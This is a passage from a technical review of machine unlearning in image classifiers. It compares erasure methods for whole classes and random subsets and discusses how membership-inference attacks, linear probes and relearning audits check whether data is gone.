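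| SCRUB | 0.0 | 88.4 | 0.95 | 86.0 | 87.6 | 0.94 |
| Stochastic CureNewton | 17.0 | 84.1 | 0.81 | 86.5 | 87.3 | 0.94 |

Gradient ascent and random relabelling badly damaged the model in both tests, but they did more damage when erasing a class. After relabelling, accuracy on the retained images was 18.7% in the class test and 41.5% in the random-subset test. Stochastic CureNewton did little damage in either test, but it also ended further from its target when erasing the class. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that gradient ascent, relabelling and SCRUB all failed to remove a class of face photographs completely.

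SCRUB scored about the same on the two tasks. But the untouched model already scored 0.94 on the random subset, so SCRUB improved on it by less than 0.01, compared with a gain of 0.92 on the class. Fine-tuning scored worse than the untouched model on the random subset. Retraining had run for only ten passes, and the extra passes of fine-tuning raised accuracy everywhere, including on test images, where it reached 88.3% compared with 83.0% for the retrained model. This difference from the retrained model lowered fine-tuning's score, but it has little to do with traces of the erased images.

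This supports the view of Schoepf and colleagues, who call random erasure on CIFAR-10 "very minor" because so many similar images remain. On their view, a gentle method is unlikely to do badly on the random task. It is also hard to show that a method has done anything. The argument depends on redundant data and on a model that does not fit its training images too closely. In Khalil and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, the retrained ResNet-18 misclassified 24% of a random tenth of the images, so an untouched model that classified them all correctly would have been 24 points from the target.

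Schoepf and colleagues also assume that similar images are cheaper to erase together. Forgetting every rocket, they suggest, should require fewer parameter changes than the total for forgetting each rocket separately, because the images share some of the parameters that store them. Their method selects a share of the parameters proportional to

log(1 + 100 |D_e|/|D|)

Raising the erased share from 1% to 10% therefore multiplies the number of selected parameters by about 3.5 instead of 10. The formula depends only on the size of the batch, so it would select the same number of parameters for 5,000 random images as for 5,000 images of rockets, although the reasoning behind it applies far better to the rockets.

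### Why fine-tuning erased one class and not another

The sharpest conflict in this literature concerns the simplest method. Fine-tuning matched retraining almost perfectly on the truck class in the experiment of Khalil and colleagues. In that of Bui and colleagues it barely affected a Fashion-MNIST class. The setups differ in several ways, and the CIFAR-10 test of Bui and colleagues helps to separate them:

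| | Bui and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | Bui and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Khalil and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Original training | 15 passes | 10 passes | 182 passes |
| Fine-tuning | perhaps 2 passes | perhaps 1 or 2 passes a round | 40 to 50 passes |
| Learning rate for fine-tuning | not given | not given | tuned from 0.01 to 0.1 |
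| Class accuracy before | 85.95% | 96.55% | 100% |
| Class accuracy after | 84.69% | 90.13% | 0% |

All three lengths of fine-tuning are estimates. Khalil and colleagues state that every method ran for 50 passes, but they also report that fine-tuning took 22% as much computation as retraining, which corresponds to 40 passes out of 182. Bui and colleagues' 2024 paper does not state the number of passes, so the other two estimates come from running times. On Fashion-MNIST, fine-tuning took about 9 seconds and fifteen passes of retraining took 61 seconds. On CIFAR-10, a round of fine-tuning took about 19 seconds and ten passes of retraining took 125 seconds.

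Architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning also failed on a ResNet-18. However, Bui and colleagues began with a ResNet already trained on ImageNet, whereas the retrained ResNet of Khalil and colleagues started from random parameters. Bui and colleagues also removed class 5 in five rounds. In the first four, the retained set still contained images of that class, so fine-tuning kept training the model to recognise it. Only the last round used data without the class, for perhaps 450 to 900 parameter updates. The results of the three runs had a standard deviation of 11 points, so in at least one of them the model had probably begun to forget the class.

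A close fit to the training data may also make it harder for fine-tuning to erase a class. Fine-tuning lowers the erased class's score only in proportion to the probability that the model assigns to that class on retained images, and a very confident model assigns it almost none. When Bui and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 for 50 passes, so that it classified 99.9% of its training images correctly, fine-tuning left accuracy on the erased class at 99.97%. But Khalil and colleagues' original model had also learned its training images perfectly, and fine-tuning still erased the truck class. A close fit may therefore slow erasure, but it evidently does not prevent it.

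That leaves the length of fine-tuning and the learning rate as the main possible explanations. The runs differ less in updates than in passes. With mini-batches of 256 images, 40 to 50 passes take between 7,000 and 9,000 updates. Two passes over the retained Fashion-MNIST images take about 1,700, if fine-tuning used the same mini-batches of 64 as the original training. A run four or five times as long could explain part of the contrast between a fall of one point and a fall of a hundred. The learning rate may matter too, because Khalil and colleagues searched rates up to 0.1, the rate at which they began training the original model. Fine-tuning at that rate is close to a second, shorter training run that starts from the old parameters.

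Together, the two studies show that fine-tuning can erase a class from a ResNet-18 under some settings but not others. They do not show which setting makes the difference, because several changed at once and the 2024 paper by Bui and colleagues gives no learning rate for fine-tuning. They also do not show that the small Fashion-MNIST network would have retained the class after a longer or more forceful run. Applying the schedule of Khalil and colleagues to the other two models could test this with little compute.

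Which task is harder for fine-tuning depends on the experimental settings. On Fashion-MNIST, fine-tuning finished about 4 points from the target accuracy on the random subset and 85 points from it on the class. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Khalil and colleagues, it finished about 1 point away on the random subset and exactly on target for the class. A fine-tuning result is therefore weak evidence of which task is harder in general.

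### Entanglement

Zhao and colleagues look for properties of an erased set that predict how hard it is to remove. One is entanglement, the extent to which erased and retained images mix in the feature space of the original model. Let φ_i be the features of image i just before the final classification step, and let μ_e, μ_r and μ be the average features of the erased set, the retained set and all the training data. The entanglement score is

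ES = [ (1/n_r) Σ ‖φ_i − μ_r‖² over D_r + (1/n_e) Σ ‖φ_i − μ_e‖² over D_e ] / [ ½ (‖μ_r − μ‖² + ‖μ_e − μ‖²) ]

The numerator measures how widely each set spreads around its own average, and the denominator measures how far apart the averages are. The score is therefore low for two compact sets that lie far apart and high for two diffuse sets with nearly the same average.

To get sets with different scores, Zhao and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their distance from the overall average and took 3,000 at a time from different parts of the ranking. The most distant images gave the lowest score, about 310, and the other two sets scored about 1,077 and 1,612. A separate experiment used the sets of low, middling and high memorisation. These are the Tug-of-War scores for a ResNet-18:

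| Method | Entanglement: low | Medium | High | Memorisation: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Ascent and descent (NegGrad+) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Random relabelling | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

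All the methods did worse as entanglement rose, and relabelling declined most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that forcing a wrong label on an erased image pulls any retained image that is a close neighbour towards the same wrong label. Their detailed results only partly support this. Between the low- and high-entanglement sets, relabelling's accuracy on retained images fell from 95.4% to 91.9%, while its accuracy on erased images went from 14 points below the retrained model's to 46 points below. Relabelling therefore did worse mainly because it lowered accuracy on the erased images too far. SalUn, which relabels images but changes only the parameters most relevant to them, even kept more of its accuracy on retained images at high entanglement than at low.

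The experiment does not isolate entanglement, either, because memorisation rises with it across the three sets. The average memorisation score was 0.08 in the low set, 0.13 in the medium set and 0.39 in the high set. The untouched model's score dropped from 0.94 to 0.76, so the methods had a larger gap to close in the high set, even without any effect from neighbours. Zhao and colleagues regard entanglement and memorisation as distinct properties, and they probably are.

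Khalil and colleagues cite this work as an explanation for why classes are easier than random subsets. The direction is right, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the features have an average squared distance V from their overall average. A small random subset of m images has about the same spread, so the numerator is close to 2V. Its average differs from the overall one only by chance, by a squared distance of about V/m, and the average of the retained set hardly moves. The score is then

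ES ≈ 2V / (V/2m) = 4m

The score is about 12,000 for 3,000 random images and about 20,000 for 5,000. Now suppose the images of ten equally large classes gather tightly around ten equally spaced centres. Removing one class gives a score of about 2. If the images are spread out enough that their average squared distance from their own centre equals the squared distance from that centre to the overall average, the score is still only about 6.

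Both tasks therefore score far outside the range of 310 to 1,612 that Zhao and colleagues tested. Their sets chosen by memorisation scored between roughly 15,000 and 33,000, in line with the estimate for random subsets. Their findings on moderate entanglement may well extend to classes and random subsets, but they tested neither. For random subsets, the score also grows in proportion to m, even though drawing more images does not bring any of them closer to its neighbours. We can therefore use it to compare sets of the same size, such as 5,000 random images and one CIFAR-10 class, but not a small batch with a large one.

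### Memorisation and worst-case batches

For random subsets, memorisation is the better-supported predictor of how hard erasure is. Most methods did worse as memorisation rose, though their performance fell less steeply than the untouched model's. Relabelling instead performed best on highly memorised images, most of which a retrained model gets wrong anyway. On the least memorised images, relabelling caused the model to get images wrong that a retrained model would still get right.

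*LoReUn* (2025) appears to contradict this. It uses an image's loss on the original model as a sign of difficulty and finds that low-loss images are hard to forget. Such images are usually typical, and the model classifies them with confidence, so Zhao and colleagues would expect them to be easy. The two findings are compatible if "hard" means different things. The model needs almost no change to treat a typical ship as a retrained model would, but making it misclassify that ship is hard because it has learned the right answer from all the other ships. Zhao and colleagues also observed that accuracy on the least memorised images was hard to lower and keep low.

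Because memorisation scores take so much computation, Zhao and colleagues also tested a substitute, the average probability that the model gave the correct label over the course of training. Its rank correlation with memorisation was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100. Recording it added time equal to about 17% of one retraining run on CIFAR-10 and 8% on CIFAR-100.

A real batch will contain images with different levels of memorisation, and Zhao and colleagues found that it helps to treat each level differently. They built an erased set from 1,000 images each of low, medium and high memorisation. Fine-tuning scored 0.85 when it removed all 3,000 at once and 0.94 when it removed the three groups in turn. Splitting the same images into three groups at random lowered the score to 0.71, so the gain came from sorting them by memorisation. The best combination scored 0.97. It left the model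 unchanged for the low-memorisation group, fine-tuned it for the medium group and applied SalUn for the high group.

Averages over random subsets can also hide batches on which a method fails badly. In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), Fan, Liu and colleagues search for the worst-case erased set directly. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the search solves two nested optimisation problems, an inner one that unlearns a candidate set by fine-tuning and an outer one that adjusts the candidate to make the result as bad as possible. This is a more pessimistic test than a random draw, but it does not by itself explain what makes the resulting set difficult, which is why Zhao and colleagues started from properties that people can interpret. A worst-case set also depends on the method used to find it. A set that defeats fine-tuning may not defeat relabelling, since the two methods performed poorly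 at opposite ends of the memorisation scale.

### What "harder" means under each measure

The experiments of Khalil and colleagues contain a second comparison that points away from their own conclusion. They recorded how often each model classified erased trucks as trucks, cars, aeroplanes or ships. A model retrained without any trucks called 69.3% of them cars, 13.5% aeroplanes and 12.6% ships. A model retrained without a random tenth of the data still recognised 97.4% of the erased trucks. The table gives the average difference from these percentages over the four labels, in points, with the figures for the original model calculated from the fact that it classified every truck correctly:

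| Method | Truck class erased | Random 10% erased |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.85 | 1.15 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Ascent and descent (NegGrad+) | 8.32 | 0.21 |
| SalUn | 2.65 | 0.28 |
| CoUn | 0.33 | 0.19 |

A whole class is harder to erase than a random subset, both by the amount of change required, which is more than 40 times larger, and by the error that remains after unlearning, which is larger for every method in the table. By accuracy and membership inference, however, the same models came closer to retraining when erasing the class. NegGrad+ shows how these measures can disagree, since it recognised no trucks, as it should, but called only 43.6% of them cars.

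The ranking changes again if difficulty is measured by the share of the original difference that a method fails to remove. Fine-tuning left about 1% for the class and 28% for the random subset, SalUn left 5% and 24%, and NegGrad+ left about 17% and 18%. By this measure the random subset is harder to erase, or at best equally hard, because its original difference was so small and the methods left a larger share of it.

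"Harder" can also refer to two risks for the model's owner. Erasing a whole class is more likely to damage the rest of the model, since gradient ascent and relabelling reduce accuracy on retained images more than they do for a random subset. With a random subset, it is harder to know when to stop, because the target accuracy is not zero and the owner cannot determine it without retraining. An owner who retires a product category would care most about the first risk. An owner who has to honour 5,000 separate requests faces the second, and their model could pass an accuracy check without having forgotten any of the requested data.

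## How can one check that the data is gone?

For a whole class, accuracy on the erased images is a sensible first check, because it should fall to zero and is far higher in an untouched model. In *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, Di, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried several methods of erasing a CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. Fine-tuning clearly failed, leaving 60.4% accuracy on the class, while SCRUB reduced it to zero.

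They also erased a random 10% of the images. A model retrained without those images classified 92.3% of them correctly, compared with 92.9% of the test images. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the erased images was 98.5%, which is enough to show that some influence remained. But reaching 92.3% would not show that the influence had gone. If a model classified all 5,000 erased images correctly, it could match the retrained model's accuracy by getting any 385 of them wrong. An unlearning method could make it misclassify 385 typical ships without changing its answers on any of the unusual images it had memorised.

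For a random subset, the main evidence has to come from membership inference. If the model responds to the erased images as it does to images it never trained on, an attacker cannot tell the two groups apart.

### A simple attack on the model's outputs

The attack that Di and colleagues used takes three steps:

1. Run the erased images and an equal number of test images through the model, and record its output for each. The output can be the loss or the full set of probabilities.
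2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They used a linear support vector machine, which separates groups with a flat boundary.
3. Measure its accuracy on examples held back from that training, repeating with ten different splits.

These are the results for a random 10% of each dataset, in per cent, where 50% is chance for the attack:

| Method | CIFAR-10: erased | Test | Attack | CIFAR-100: erased | Test | Attack |
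|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 92.3 | 92.9 | 50.7 | 69.3 | 70.4 | 51.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.5 | 91.1 | 54.1 | 99.8 | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.0 | 93.0 | 55.0 | 100.0 | 71.6 | 69.8 |
| Random relabelling | 98.1 | 92.2 | 52.2 | 84.8 | 66.7 | 58.1 |

Gradient ascent had hardly changed the CIFAR-10 model, which still classified almost every erased image correctly, but the attack was right only 55.0% of the time. On this model, successful unlearning and almost no unlearning differ by only about four points, so an attack accuracy of 52% is hard to interpret. This difference is much larger on CIFAR-100, where the model depends more on memorisation.

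An even simpler attack uses only the loss and guesses "erased" whenever it is at or below some threshold t. If the two groups are equally large, its accuracy is

½ + ½ [F_e(t) − F_test(t)]

where F_e(t) and F_test(t) are the shares of erased and test images with a loss of at most t. The largest gap between the two shares, over all thresholds, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which Di and colleagues also report. For gradient ascent it was 0.140 on CIFAR-10 and 0.492 on CIFAR-100. The best threshold would therefore have been right about 57.0% and 74.6% of the time, which beats the support vector machine on both datasets. A low score for one attack does not mean that every attack would fail, even with the same information.

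### U-LiRA: a separate test for each image

A single loss threshold ignores that some images are much harder than others. A model could have a low loss on a typical ship without having trained on it, but the same loss on a dog mislabelled "cat" could be strong evidence that the model trained on that image.

Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, deal with this by adapting the likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, which judges each image against its own history. They call the adapted version U-LiRA. To test an image z, the attacker trains "shadow models" that imitate the target:

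1. Train some models with z in the data, then apply the unlearning algorithm to erase it.
2. Train other models that never use z.
3. Record how the models in each group respond to z, which gives two distributions.
4. Query the target model on z, and decide which distribution makes its response more likely.

The decision depends on the ratio

Λ(z) = p(response | trained on z, then unlearned) / p(response | never trained on z)

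If unlearning works, the two distributions coincide and the attack is right half the time. The attacker also runs the unlearning algorithm, so the attack can exploit overcorrection. If an algorithm makes the model unusually unsure about erased images, a test that checks only for low losses will miss them, but U-LiRA can learn that pattern.

Hayes and colleagues justify assuming such a strong attacker by noting that most approximate methods state no threat model, a description of whom the method should protect against. A formal certificate, where one exists, limits the accuracy of any attack of this kind.

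U-LiRA requires training many models. According to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), the original experiment used 256 models and 40 random erased sets for each model, with 20 images per set, all from class 5. That makes 10,240 combinations of model and erased set, so each of the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class would be in about 41 of them. *Attribute-to-Delete* used 50 models for its own tests. An owner who can train even 50 models can retrain once, so U-LiRA is more useful to researchers testing an algorithm than to an owner checking one erasure. Sets of 20 images from one class also differ greatly from a batch of 5,000 drawn from ten classes, and Hayes and colleagues note that some approximate methods perform much worse on small erased sets.

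For larger random batches, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, used RMIA, another strong attack, with 128 reference models. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the attack ranks a random erased image as more likely to be training data than a random test image. Again, 50% is chance. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

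| Method | Random 10% | Random 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Images still in the training set | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 52.1 | 51.7 |
| Random relabelling | 51.3 | 50.8 |
| SalUn | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| AMUN | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Retrained model | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The top row gives the score for images that the model has not unlearned at all, which serves as a baseline for the other rows. Compared with that baseline, fine-tuning left about 15% of the detectable difference for the smaller batch, and gradient ascent left 77%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's own method, AMUN, was indistinguishable from retraining. It fine-tunes the model on copies of the erased images, altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them.

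These results assume that the method can use the retained images. With only the erased 10% to work from, relabelling scored 61.9% and SalUn 61.1%, not far below the score for images still in the training set. An owner who has deleted or lost the original data could not rely on getting the better scores.

### Why the comparison has to stay within the class

The same simple attack gives a very different result for class erasure. When Di and colleagues applied it to a model retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, the attack was right 99.35% of the time. The usual standard treats 50% as ideal, so by that standard the retrained model failed almost completely, even though it had never trained on any of the erased images.

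The attack was distinguishing the content of the images. The retrained model was 93.3% accurate on the test images, but it could not name the erased class, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 90% if a tenth of the images had come from that class. The comparison images must therefore have come from the other nine classes. To separate erased dogs from ships, cars and cats, an attacker needs only to recognise dogs, and the model's outputs for dogs are unlike those for anything else. The attack scored above 99% on every method in the experiment, from fine-tuning, which left 60.4% accuracy on the erased class, to SCRUB, which left 0%. The score therefore gave no useful information about any of the methods.

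Using the full test set would not solve the problem. If it covers all ten classes equally, an attacker who answers "erased" for every dog image is right about 100% of the erased images and 90% of the test images, or 95% overall.

When a whole class such as dogs is erased, the attack should compare the erased training images of dogs with test images of dogs. A model retrained without the class has seen neither group, so the attack's accuracy should fall to 50%. A clearly higher accuracy suggests that traces of the training images remain. Kurmanji and colleagues apply the same principle in SCRUB's rewinding step.

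Comparing within the class leaves fewer images, so a small remaining trace of the data could easily go unnoticed. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a balanced comparison uses 2,000 images, and chance alone moves the attack's accuracy by about 1.1 points (one standard error). CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, which raises the standard error to about 3.5 points.

U-LiRA avoids the confound because it compares different models' responses to the same image. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny used it to test whether a prediction on an erased CIFAR-10 class came from an unlearned or a retrained model. The attack was right 71.9% of the time for SCRUB, 72.6% for fine-tuning, 84.5% for gradient ascent, 96.8% for relabelling and 97.5% for SalUn. Even for the best of the twelve methods, a variant of his own, it was right 67.7% of the time. These are rough estimates because he used only three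 shadow models of each kind, so small differences between methods mean little. The result for SalUn is still striking, since RMIA could hardly detect SalUn on a random subset.

### Where the wrong answers go

SalUn's poor result probably comes from relabelling at random, since a retrained model favours similar classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny built a test on this difference, called MIA-NN, for "nearest neighbour":

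1. For each retained class, train a classifier that uses only the model's score for that class to tell its test images from those of the other retained classes.
2. Apply it to test images of the erased class, and record the share that it accepts.
3. Repeat with several retrained models, and take the retained class with the highest average share as the nearest neighbour.
4. Measure the same share for the unlearned model, and compare.

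For cars in CIFAR-10, the nearest neighbour was "truck". Based on the retrained models' truck scores, 89.6% of the cars looked like trucks. The share was 75.7% after fine-tuning, 34.3% after relabelling, 8.8% after SCRUB and 5.2% after SalUn. On MNIST, with the digit 8 erased and 3 as its neighbour, the share was 73.9% after retraining and 6.1% after SalUn.

In the same study, SalUn reached zero accuracy on the erased CIFAR-10 class, so accuracy alone did not reveal a large difference from retraining. MIA-NN uses no training images of the erased class and needs retrained models to set the target, so despite its name, it checks how well a method imitates retraining. It does not show that anyone could identify a particular erased photograph.

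Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's own method for class erasure, TRW, gives the erased class zero probability and divides the rest among the other classes, with more going to similar ones. It reached 82.1% for cars, but that test uses the same idea as TRW, so the U-LiRA result of 71.1% is more independent evidence. The U-LiRA result is close to those for SCRUB and fine-tuning.

### Passing the usual checks with one parameter

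A model can pass even a within-class membership test and still recognise the class. If its features identify dogs in training images and dogs in new images equally well, the test cannot tell the two groups apart, even though the model has kept what it learned about dogs in general. Several studies from 2026 therefore examine the model's internals.

*Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* provides the simplest demonstration. Its BiasShift procedure subtracts a constant β from the erased class's bias, the number that the final layer adds to that class's score:

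b_c ← b_c − β

On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, subtracting β = 15 from the erased class's score reduced accuracy on that class from 93.2% to zero. Accuracy on the retained classes rose from 95.5% to 96.1%, because the model could no longer mistake their images for the erased class. The operation took 0.018 seconds. It divides the odds of the erased class against any other by about 3.3 million and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so anyone with the parameters could add 15 back and recover the original model.

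BiasShift is a diagnostic tool, and the paper does not recommend it as an unlearning method.

The paper also warns that an unusually low bias reveals which class is missing, and proposes three scores that measure how far the erased class's bias lies from the others. These scores need careful interpretation because, in the paper's own experiment, retraining without three classes also made those classes' biases much smaller than the rest, as the derivative of the loss predicts. A method that keeps the erased class's bias near the others may hide the class better, but it makes the bias less like a retrained model's.

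### Probing the features

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested whether the information survives in the network's features. They froze the unlearned network, trained a linear probe on its features using images from all classes, including the erased ones, and measured the probe's accuracy on the erased classes. After random relabelling was used to remove one CIFAR-10 class, the model's accuracy on that class was zero, but the probe's was 92.5%, close to the 94.0% reached by a probe on the original model.

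Taken alone, that number exaggerates the failure. The probe also recognised 77.4% of the erased class's images from the features of a retrained model. The relevant evidence is how much better the probe does on an unlearned model than on a retrained one. In all the tests below, the unlearned models' own accuracy on the erased classes was at most 5.5%, while the probe's accuracy, in per cent, was much higher:

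| Erased classes | Original | Retrained | Random relabelling | SalUn | SCRUB | NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 94.0 | 77.4 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 74.8 | 67.1 |
| CIFAR-10, three | 94.0 | 67.3 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 78.2 | 73.9 |
| CIFAR-100, one | 75.0 | 85.2 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ten | 75.9 | 60.9 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 66.9 | 62.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, one | 60.8 | 46.4 | 58.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
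| Tiny ImageNet, twenty | 66.1 | 30.4 | 57.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 54.7 |

The results for erasing a single class are mixed. On CIFAR-10, Relabelling and SalUn left far more information than retraining did, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ left less. On CIFAR-100, all four methods left less. When several classes were erased at once, all four left more information than retraining on every dataset, by at least 24 points for twenty Tiny ImageNet classes. Larger class batches therefore give stronger evidence that the model retains information about the erased classes.

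Gao and colleagues explain the survival through a pattern called neural collapse. When a network has almost no training error left, the features of each class gather around their mean μ_k, and the final layer's weights for the class, w_k, point in the same direction. Assuming that this pattern holds exactly and that the features stay fixed, they prove that gradient ascent combined with training on the retained set ends with

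w_k = −(1 − γ) μ_k, where 0 < γ < 1

After relabelling, the weights point away from the erased class, so its images receive a very low score for their old label. But the network's internal representations of those images still cluster in the same place. Relabelling cut the model's accuracy on the erased class to almost zero within the first few updates, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout. When relabelling could change only the final layer, the model kept 93.4% accuracy on the retained classes and had zero on the erased one, slightly better than when relabelling could change the whole network.

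They propose to prevent this by tying each class's final weights to the mean of its features. Combined with UNSIR on CIFAR-10, this reduced the probe's accuracy to 31.2%, below the retrained model's 77.4%. But combined with random relabelling, it left the model itself with 80.7% accuracy on the erased class. The aim is also stricter than matching a retrained model.

### Relearning a class without its images

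A probe learns from labelled images of the erased class, so it may partly measure what those images can teach a new classifier. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, removed that help. Their audit uses only the unlearned model and the name of the erased class:

1. Draw random vectors of the size that the final layer takes as input, and let that layer classify them.
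2. For each retained class, keep the vectors with the most confident predictions under their predicted label.
3. Relabel the least confident ones, which lie near the boundaries between classes, as the erased class.
4. Train only the final layer on these artificial examples, then test it on real images.

The random vectors do not need to resemble features of real images. If the features of the erased class still lie together in a region that the model does not firmly assign to any retained class, a small update in the right direction can be enough to recover the erased class. One update provably helps when the average artificial example points sufficiently in the direction of the class's average real features.

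They erased single classes from a ResNet-18, testing all ten in CIFAR-10 and ten in each of the other datasets. The table gives average test accuracy on the erased class, in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10: unlearned | CIFAR-10: relearned | CIFAR-100: relearned | Tiny ImageNet: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 32.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 32.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
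| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 23.1 | 69.3 | 30.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 33.2 | 75.0 | 35.8 |
| Random relabelling | 12.8 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 49.6 |
| SalUn | 8.4 | 80.9 | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 95.2 | 61.4 | 33.8 |
| Incompetent teacher | 1.1 | 96.2 | 97.1 | 44.2 |

When Bui and colleagues used DELETE to erase a Fashion-MNIST class, its accuracy matched that of retraining almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10 its output was again faultless, with zero accuracy on the erased class and 95.0% on the rest, yet the audit recovered the class almost completely, and accuracy on the retained classes fell to 90.8%. A method whose outputs are among the best can therefore be among the worst at removing the erased class from inside the model.

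To weigh recovery against such damage, Dehghani and colleagues define a relearning score:

RS = 2 R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f)

R_f is the rise in accuracy on the erased class, and R_r is one minus any fall in accuracy on the retained classes. The CIFAR-10 averages give scores of about 0.96 for DELETE and 0.49 for the retrained model. Only the difference, 0.47, is evidence that training on the class affected the score. Because the paper treats the audit as a worst-case test, it reports the highest score over the erased classes, so its headline figures are higher than these averages.

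The linear probes and the relearning audit largely agree on CIFAR-10. In both, SalUn and random relabelling left much more of the erased data's influence than retraining did, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ left about as much or less. On CIFAR-10, the erased data was easier to relearn after SalUn than after retraining, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet it was harder. Only random relabelling and the incompetent teacher left it easier to relearn than retraining did on all three datasets. The audit is also less dependable when several classes are erased at once, because an artificial example near a boundary does not naturally belong to one erased class or another. On CIFAR-100, DELETE's audit score was zero with five erased classes and 0.28 with ten.

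### Finding out which class is missing

Some attackers may want to know only which class the owner removed. In a face-recognition system, that could reveal who has left a company or asked for deletion. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the removed class from the unlearned model alone, on four datasets with ten classes each.

One group of attacks requires the model's parameters and a few training images. The attacker trains new final layers on images from known classes and measures how far each one is from the target model's final layer. Other attacks need no training data. The attacker starts with random noise and adjusts the image to make the model as confident as possible in a given class. The confidence becomes high for retained classes but tends to stay low for an erased class. An attacker who has the parameters can use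 gradients to adjust the image, while one who sees only the output probabilities can use a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates candidate images.

With one class erased, the average success rates were about 92% for the best attack on the parameters, 98% for the image-based attack with access to the parameters and 77% for the one without. Zheng and colleagues compare these rates with a baseline of 50%, but they define success as the share of all classes that the attacker correctly sorts into erased and retained. If that means one erased class out of ten, an attacker who always answers "retained" is right 90% of the time. The 98% is therefore informative, but the 77% is lower than that attacker's score. With three erased classes, always answering "retained" scores 70%, and the two image-based attacks reached about 91% and 76%.

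These attacks do not show whether unlearning failed. The image-based attack with access to the parameters succeeded at least 99.7% of the time against retrained models with one class missing. A model that has never learned a class is bound to behave differently on it, so even perfect unlearning of a class may reveal that the class is gone. An owner who wants to conceal this needs another safeguard, such as restricting access to the model.

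### How much depends on the starting model

All these measurements also depend on chance. A training seed fixes the random choices made in training the original model, and an unlearning seed fixes those made in erasing data from it. Researchers often train one model and run unlearning on it several times. In *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) compared running unlearning on one trained model with eleven different seeds to running it once on each of eleven separately trained models. They erased classes and subclasses from ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20.

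The two designs could lead to very different conclusions about the same method. The problem was worst for selective synaptic dampening (SSD), the parameter-shrinking method that Schoepf and colleagues adapted, and for a variant called LFSSD. Neither uses randomness, so repeating them on one model gives the same result every time, which can look like perfect reliability. But their results varied more across separately trained models than those of the other methods did.

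If Z is the accuracy after unlearning and S is the training seed, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(Z) = Var(E[Z | S]) + E[Var(Z | S)]

Repeated runs on one model estimate only the variance for that seed and miss the first term, the variation between starting models. For a deterministic method the second term is zero, so they miss all the variance. If SSD erased a class completely from one model but left 40% accuracy in another, all eleven runs on the first would show complete erasure. A single model can also lead to an overestimate of the variance, because its results may be unusually variable.

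Lanyon and colleagues tested only one example of the single-model design for each dataset, so they show that it can mislead but not how often. They report a similar pattern for membership inference but do not include those results.

In the relearning audit, the accuracy of retrained CIFAR-10 models on the erased class recovered to between 12% and 54%, depending on the class, so a result for trucks alone could be a poor guide to the other nine. Likewise, a test of random-subset erasure should cover several subsets. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny ran each method 27 times for the RMIA tests, combining three trained models, three random subsets and three unlearning runs. On the 10% subset, SalUn's AUC differed from retraining's by 0.9 points, with standard deviations of about 0.5 for SalUn and 0.4 for retraining, so a single run could easily have shown no difference.

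An owner or researcher could choose tests as follows:

| Test | Random subset | Whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the erased images | compare with test accuracy; a match proves little | should be zero; a change to the final layer is enough to pass |
| Membership inference | the main test, preferably with a separate judgement for each image | compare only with test images of the same class |
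| Labels given to the erased images | most should stay correct | compare with the labels a retrained model gives |
| Linear probes and relearning | of little use, because similar images remain | measure the excess over a retrained model |
| Repetition | several trained models and several random subsets | several trained models and several classes |

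## Does it pay to collect requests and erase them together?

With full retraining, collecting requests always saves computation, because the owner trains one model for K requests instead of K models. Retraining ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took Bui and colleagues about 125 seconds, so handling 60 requests separately would take a little over two hours of training, and handling them in one batch would take about two minutes. The saving is less obvious for methods that retrain only part of a model or update it without retraining. With any method, batching delays erasure for people who ask early, because they have to wait until the last request arrives.

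### Sharded training

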